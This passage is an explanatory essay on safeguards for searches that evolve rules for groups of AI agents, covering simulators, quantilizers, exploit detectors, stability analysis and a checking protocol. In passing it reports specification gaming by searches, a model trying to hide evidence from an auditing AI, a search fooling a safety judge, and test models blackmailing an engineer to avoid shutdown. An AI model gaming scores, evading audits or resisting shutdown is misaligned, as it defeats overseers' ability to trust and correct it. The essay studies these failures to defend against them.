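Unlike designers of rules for people, designers of AI constitutions can run the agents that the rules will govern. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, GPT-OSS-120B itself played every game, which removed the error that an imitation of the model would have introduced. But the world around the agents is still simulated, and in the multiplier experiment, the same model did badly under the same rules once the game changed.

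The agents can also change much faster than people do. A company may replace the underlying model overnight, or newcomers running a different model may join the group. The rules will then have been tested on a different population from the one using them, as happens when a search uses simulated people. Retesting is cheap, at least in a small game. At the price per game that Kumar and colleagues paid, ten games with a new model or a mix of models would cost roughly $3 to $6.

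If the group also includes people, designers face both problems. They can run the AI agents directly, but they still need a trial with real participants.

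## Safeguards in the simulator, the search and the review of rules

Trials with people are too slow and expensive to run on every candidate, so designers need to catch most faults earlier. They can change the simulator, change how candidates are selected during the search, or examine the finished rules. Most of the evidence on these safeguards comes from robots and computer programs. There is much less evidence for norms, so the case for a safeguard often depends on reasoning about how it works.

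### Varying what a rule must not rely on

No simulator copies the world exactly. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, proposed making the inaccurate parts useless to the search instead of correcting them. The designer lists the few features of the real world that a robot may use, and models those roughly. Everything else in the simulator changes at random from one trial to the next. A robot that relies on any of it does well in some trials and badly in others, so robots that ignore it score better on average. The permitted features also vary, but only slightly, so that the evolved robots tolerate errors in the model.

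The variation has to come between trials. In earlier work, Nick Jakobi and colleagues added extra noise throughout every trial. This produced controllers that relied on the noise and failed on the real robot, which had less of it.

Jakobi tested the method on a wheeled robot about six centimetres wide. It drove down a corridor, passed a lamp on its left or right, and had to turn towards that side at a T-junction. The simulator, about 300 lines of code, contained no junction. It moved the robot from one straight corridor into another and placed it sideways. This left a wall behind the robot where a real junction has an opening. The program therefore made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall high in some trials, low in others and random in the rest. Evolution took about four hours, while running every trial on the real robot would have taken more than 17 months. One evolved network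 then made the correct turn in all 60 trials on the real robot. Twenty of these were in a corridor 11 centimetres wide, narrower than any in the simulator.

That result is convincing for one network on one task. But the maze experiment had no comparison group evolved without the variation, so it doesn't show how much the variation contributed.

For a norm search, the designer would first decide what the rules may rely on, such as agents being able to gather, deposit and talk. The rules shouldn't rely on one map, on a message taking a whole turn, on contributions earning 50%, or on every partner running GPT-OSS-120B, so these would be set at random for each game. The grid-world rule against broadcasts would then survive only if silence also helped when sending a message didn't use up a turn. A rule that works only when all six agents run the same model would lose points whenever an agent running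 a different model joined.

This costs more. Jakobi averaged ten trials per candidate, and ten games for each of 90 constitutions would mean 900 games, or $250 to $500 at the price Kumar and colleagues paid. Chance also affects the results more, because a candidate may get ten easy games. Giving every candidate in a generation the same ten games would remove most of that advantage.

Jakobi says the hardest part is spotting what to vary. In hide-and-seek, box surfing still emerged when the layout varied, because the faulty physics stayed the same. Varying the conditions would also fail to expose a rule that depends on lying if lying is rewarded in all of them.

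### Measuring the gap between simulation and reality

Another approach leaves the simulator as it is and learns where not to trust it. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, introduce a "transferability function", which estimates from a description of a solution how well the simulation predicts what that solution will do on the real robot. The search then has two main objectives for each candidate c:

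maximise F(c) and minimise D(c)

F is the score in simulation, and D is the estimated gap between simulated and real behaviour. The search tests a few candidates on the robot, measures the gap for each, and uses those measurements to estimate D for the rest.

Suppose gait A covers 2.0 metres in simulation with an estimated gap of 1.5, gait B covers 1.6 with a gap of 0.2, and gait C covers 1.4 with a gap of 0.4. B beats C on both counts, so the search drops C. It keeps A and B because neither beats the other on both counts. The designer would probably choose B. Koos, Mouret and Doncieux give the full account of the method in *The Transferability Approach*, also from 2013. They report good, transferable controllers for a small wheeled robot and a four-legged walker after only about ten experiments on each physical robot.

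For norms, the more realistic setting might be a group that includes people, or a larger world with several models. A designer would try perhaps ten constitutions there, record how much each result differed from the simulated one, and relate the differences to features such as how much the agents talk or punish. If punishment rules transferred badly, the search would then avoid them. Koster and colleagues also alternated between simulation and real players, but they used the games with real players to improve the simulated ones.

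Ten trials can't cover every kind of rule, so the estimate will be poor for a constitution unlike any the designer has tried. The method also misses exploits that work equally well in both settings. If two strong agents can keep the others away from the trees in the real group too, the gap is zero and the rule looks ideal.

When neither method prevents an exploit, designers go back to patching. *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (2026) describes a search for solar-panel structures. In the first runs, some designs scored extremely well because they had tiers that floated in the air or shapes that exploited the coarse steps in the optics program. A coding agent and a human expert examined the top designs, rewrote the scoring or the physics to exclude the exploits they found, and restarted the search. This process depends on a reviewer who can recognise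 an impossible structure. A society of agents has few laws as clear as those of physics, apart from simple accounting rules, such as that a group can't deposit more than it has gathered.

### Choosing a winner

Rerunning the winner removes a lucky score and takes less computation than any other safeguard in the search itself. Jakobi's program did this continuously. Whenever two parents produced a child, it scored all three, so a lucky parent soon lost its advantage. Scoring all three triples the number of evaluations. Rerunning also doesn't remove an exploit that works every time, because the exploit scores high again on each new run.

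A different safeguard is to limit how hard the search selects. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, a system that chooses at random among the better options instead of taking the best. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announces the proposal, uses the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) defines a q-quantilizer as a system that starts from a base distribution, such as what people normally do, ranks the options by score, and picks at random from the top fraction q. No option can then become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution.

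Suppose a language model independently writes 1,000 constitutions, and one contains an exploit that gives it the highest score. Choosing the top scorer always selects the exploit. A 0.1-quantilizer picks at random from the 100 highest scorers, so it selects the exploit with a probability of 1%. Leaving the exploit aside, though, the quantilizer picks a worse constitution on average. If quality follows a normal distribution and the score measures it well, the best of 1,000 is about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean and the top 100 average about 1.75, so the designer gives up nearly half the gain.

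Quantilizing can also limit harm from effects the score leaves out. If the base options lose at most k on average through these effects, a q-quantilizer loses at most k/q on average. Ryan Carey shows that this is the best available guarantee when the effects can be very bad but only moderately good. If they can be arbitrarily good or bad, quantilizing guarantees nothing, and copying the base behaviour is the safest choice.

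Carey also ran three experiments with recorded human play. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was meant to hop forward, but the score measured how far it leaned. A system trained to maximise the score leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers beat the maximising system on the true goal in all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation of the human players, the strictest quantilizer did much better at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

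An evolutionary search would weaken the limit, because each generation becomes the base for the next. Keeping the better half can double an exploit's share in one generation, so over ten generations the share can grow by a factor of up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Quantilizing therefore suits independent drafts better than drafts evolved over many generations. It also protects only against rare faults. If most drafts for the public goods game include "Contribute 10 tokens every round", a draft chosen at random from the top 10% will probably include it too.

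Designers can also keep several scores separate. A sum such as the Stability Score lets a gain in one term hide a loss in another, and dividing by a benchmark can hide a loss altogether, as it did when the multiplier fell to 0.75. Separate records of tokens per player, the poorest player's wealth and the number of false announcements would have shown more. It helps to use some of these measures only as alarms, not for selection, as Kramár and colleagues recommend, because the search can exploit any measure that influences selection. This safeguard cannot detect problems in anything the designers did not think to record.

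### Detectors and cut-offs

Ishibashi and colleagues built an exploit detector into Vesper, a search system in which coding agents write the variations. After each program receives its score, a second agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Vesper keeps flagged programs out of the pool of parents, which stops an inflated score from spreading a program's code through the population.

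Vesper was tested on the standard geometry problem of fitting 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 to maximize the sum of their radii. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, the detector flagged 7.8% of programs on average, and 16.6% when the agents could also look up the history of earlier attempts. With the cheaper GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, it flagged none. Runs with the stronger model and no detector produced raw scores above 10¹⁰, which are impossible for any valid packing.

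Ishibashi and colleagues' published results don't support their conclusion that the detector improved the stronger model's search. In the runs without a detector, they discarded every score above 3 before reporting the best one. With those scores removed, the results for the two set-ups using the stronger model were as follows:

| GPT-5.2-Codex | Best score with detector | Best score with cut-off only | Programs with detector | Programs with cut-off only |
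|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without history | 2.63599 | 2.63599 | 338 | 452 |
| With history | 2.63110 | 2.63599 | 568 | 742 |

The detector used up tokens, so the search produced about a quarter fewer programs and ended with equal or slightly worse scores. The weaker model also did slightly worse with the detector, which had nothing to find. With only two runs for each set-up, these small differences may be due to chance, but there is no sign of a benefit. The study does not report how often the detector missed exploits or raised false alarms.

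The cut-off worked because geometry limits honest scores. The circles can't cover more than the area of the square, and it follows that the radii add up to at most

√(26/π) ≈ 2.88

Any score above 3 is therefore an exploit. A false score of 2.7 would have passed, even though it would beat the best known result of about 2.636. A detector that reads the code might catch it.

Norm searches can also use such limits. The grid-world's published rules cap the score at 0.4, so with no extra effort, an automatic alarm at that level would have prompted the team to check the game logs as soon as a constitution scored higher.

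A detector for norms would need to read such logs too, because a constitution may be harmless as written while the agents under it exploit a bug. *Evo-Bench* (2026) tests how well language models improve the software around an AI agent. These models could see expected answers and search the web, so the researchers separated them from the agents that took the test and had another AI system audit the full record of every run. One model, MiniMax M3, tried to hide evidence that the detector could see. Such an audit becomes less reliable as models get better at hiding things from it.

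A search can also exploit the detector. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a MAP-Elites search by Samvelyan and colleagues for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. A second model scored each answer by how likely it was to be unsafe. The search found prompts that produced safe answers which the second model scored as unsafe. The team then switched to a judge that compared answers instead of scoring them one at a time, which was harder to exploit. In a search for norms, a judge could compare the records of two groups of agents and choose the better-run group. It would still miss a fault that both groups share, and a constitution might win by making agents sound cooperative.

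### Tests unlike the search

Robotics researchers have long known that a controller scored in one or a few environments may fail in others. *How to Promote Generalisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, by Pinville, Koos and colleagues, distinguishes robustness in conditions close to those of the search from broader generalisation. Held-out tests for norms need the same distinction, since six new maps for the same game test mainly robustness.

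In tests by Anthropic, AI models facing fictional dilemmas sometimes misbehaved, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes several attempts to train this behaviour out of older Claude models. Training on cases like those in the test improved the models' results on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people about ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, although the training examples were quite different from the test.

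Kutasov and colleagues trained individual models rather than searching for rules for a group, so their result doesn't transfer directly. But it shows that researchers can mistake a good result on familiar-looking cases for a general improvement. They should therefore test a constitution evolved on one public goods game with different pay-offs, with a newcomer who ignores the rules, and in a game with another structure, such as a common pool that can run dry. Even these tests would miss a norm that works differently outside testing.

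A held-out test also becomes less useful each time it guides a change to the search. A designer who dislikes the result, changes the search and runs the same test again has begun to select for searches that do well on that test. After a few rounds, the test is part of the search and the designer needs a new one.

### Rivals that look for gaps

Unlike a fixed test, a self-interested agent can search for ways to exploit the rules. The designer can add such an agent and patch the gaps it finds, as Liu and colleagues did in SocioHack. The agents used should include very simple ones, like the short program that beat the grid-world constitution. Agents can miss loopholes, as they did in SocioHack, so failing to find any is weak evidence that the rules have none. However, SocioHack's training-time defences were too weak to replace this kind of test.

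Some of the review of rules can be done on paper, using evolutionary game theory to test whether a rule would survive if agents could switch to whatever served them best. Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues (2017) built a norm search around this test in *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems*. They call a norm evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone follows it, an agent that switches to another norm does worse. If the agent does equally well after switching, the established norm is stable only if it does better than the other norm among agents who follow the other norm.

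Their simulated cars meet at a junction. A car gets 1 point for driving on safely, 0.7 for stopping safely and 0 for a collision. Suppose half the cars never give way and half give way to the right. The program calculates a fitness of 0.25 for never giving way and 0.60 for giving way, with an average of 0.425. It then updates the share of cars using each norm:

new share = old share + old share × (fitness − average fitness)

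For the cars that give way, this is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.60 − 0.425) ≈ 0.59. The norm spreads until everyone follows it. After that, a car on the left that doesn't stop will collide, and a car on the right that stops loses time, so neither gains by switching.

In 1,000 simulations, cars at junctions where one had to stop always settled on a rule that avoided collisions, giving way to the right in 49% of cases and to the left in 51%. The journal version, *Off-line synthesis of evolutionarily stable normative systems* (Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2018), extends the method to situations that affect one another.

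Stability depends on what the agents want, which may not be what the designer wants. Morales and colleagues get safe norms only if the cars care enough about avoiding collisions. Behind a car that might or might not brake, some populations settled on driving on and accepting the risk, because it saved time. (This happened in 10% of cases according to the text of the preprint and 90% according to its table.)

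The public goods constitution shows the same limit. A player who keeps 10 tokens while the other five contribute gains 10 − 10m/6 tokens compared with contributing, which is 7.5 at m = 1.5 and 8.75 at m = 0.75. If all five obey the second rule, they take 15 tokens from the free-rider, which is more than the gain in both cases. The rules therefore deter free-riding even at m = 0.75, when contributing makes everyone poorer. A review that checked only for free-riders would pass a rule that keeps the group contributing at a loss.

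The calculation also shows that a player who contributes 10 tokens but never punishes earns as much as the others while nobody free-rides, and more once somebody does. Nothing therefore stops such players from replacing punishers, and the constitution as a whole isn't stable by Morales and colleagues' definition. This may not matter for agents that simply follow instructions, but it would if a developer trained the agents on their earnings or if users dropped agents that earned less.

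### Reading the rules and watching them run

A reader of the rules can find problems that the score never penalised, such as the grid-world constitution's exception for self-defence, which never applies. Reading takes minutes, and the reader can consider situations that no game has produced. AlphaEvolve's critique agent reviewed the scoring in a similar way.

Reviewers can't tell how agents will act on a rule just by reading it. The rule to punish low contributors is clear, yet players seem to have ignored it, and the wording of the coding procedure that Shao and colleagues evolved gave no hint of its effect on refusals. Reviewers have to check the game logs to find out whether broadcasts are true, whether punishment happens and where a group's wood comes from.

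Neither method is enough alone, because a log contains only the situations that came up, and someone reading the rules has to think of the others. It makes sense to read the rules first, list the situations in which they might go wrong, and then run games that create those situations. An exploit can still go unnoticed if it uses an unknown bug in a situation that the reader had no reason to suspect.

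### Control and creativity

All these safeguards restrict the search. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, describe a tension between control and creativity. People use open-ended search because it finds things they would not have thought of, and they can't fully specify in advance which surprises they want. Control tight enough to keep out harmful surprises may also remove the ones that made the search worthwhile.

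The methods above show this tension. Jakobi warns that with too much random variation, no reliable solution evolves. A quantilizer gives up much of the possible improvement. Vesper's detector reduced the number of programs the search could try. A reviewer who rejected every strange result would also have rejected a valid one, the robot that walked on its elbows.

The case for tight control is stronger for norms than for mathematics or robot gaits, because a strange rule affects everyone who lives under it and no program can check it fully, as a program can with some proofs. The benefits of strangeness have also been modest so far, since a person could easily have written "Deposit what you carry" or "Contribute 10 tokens". One compromise is to let the search run freely, as Hjelmblom did, and have people write the final rules from what it finds. This keeps most of the search's creativity without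 turning its ideas directly into rules, but it relies on the editor to notice a bad idea that scored well.

### A protocol for "Contribute 10 tokens every round"

The public goods rule that Niranjani and colleagues evolved is a good test case because the failure is known and the checks are cheap. The costs below assume that a public goods game costs about as much as a grid-world game, roughly $0.28 to $0.56, since both involve at most 180 agent turns.

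| Check | Result for this rule | Does it catch the failure? | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask what the rule assumes | It assumes that contributing makes the group richer | Yes | A few minutes |
| Run ten fresh games at m = 1.5 | The score stays near 0.47 | No | $3–6 |
| Check on paper whether free-riding pays | It doesn't, at m = 1.5 or 0.75, if everyone punishes | No | A few minutes |
| Add a scripted free-rider at m = 1.5 | Shows whether the others really punish | No | $3–6 for ten games |
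| Run ten games at m = 0.75 and read the score | The score rises slightly, to 0.477 | No | $3–6 |
| Count the tokens in those games | Players average 226, but would have 300 by keeping everything | Yes | None |
| Run ten games at m = 0.75 with no constitution | These groups score 0.513, above the evolved rules | Yes | $3–6 |

The first check would have been enough, since anyone who asks about other multipliers can see without running a game that the rule loses money when m is below 1, but it fails if nobody asks. The games at m = 0.75 don't depend on that insight, but they reveal the loss only if someone counts tokens or runs a comparison group. Ten games judged by the Stability Score alone would have wrongly suggested that the rule worked.

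A designer who didn't know the rule would fail at m = 0.75 could still have found the failure by testing each of the game's main numbers at half and double its usual value. Those numbers are the multiplier, the number of players, the tokens per round, the cost of punishment and the time between eliminations. One game per setting makes ten games, or about $3 to $6. The usual multiplier is 1.5, so halving it gives 0.75. One game at that multiplier would have been enough to notice the failure, because a group that contributes everything always ends with a quarter less than it could have kept. Small failures would need more games.

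These checks only detect the problem. The search could prevent it by testing every candidate at both multipliers, which would take about 30 more games and cost $8 to $17. Under the Stability Score, a group that always contributes everything gets 0.475 at each multiplier. A group that contributes only when m is above 1 gets 0.475 at m = 1.5 and 0.6 at m = 0.75, for an average of about 0.54, so the search would rank the conditional rule higher if the language model proposed it.

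If the model never did, "contribute everything" and "contribute nothing" would tie. A group that contributes nothing scores 0.35 at m = 1.5 and 0.6 at m = 0.75, which averages 0.475, the same as a group that contributes everything. The search would then pick one of the two as the constitution by chance.
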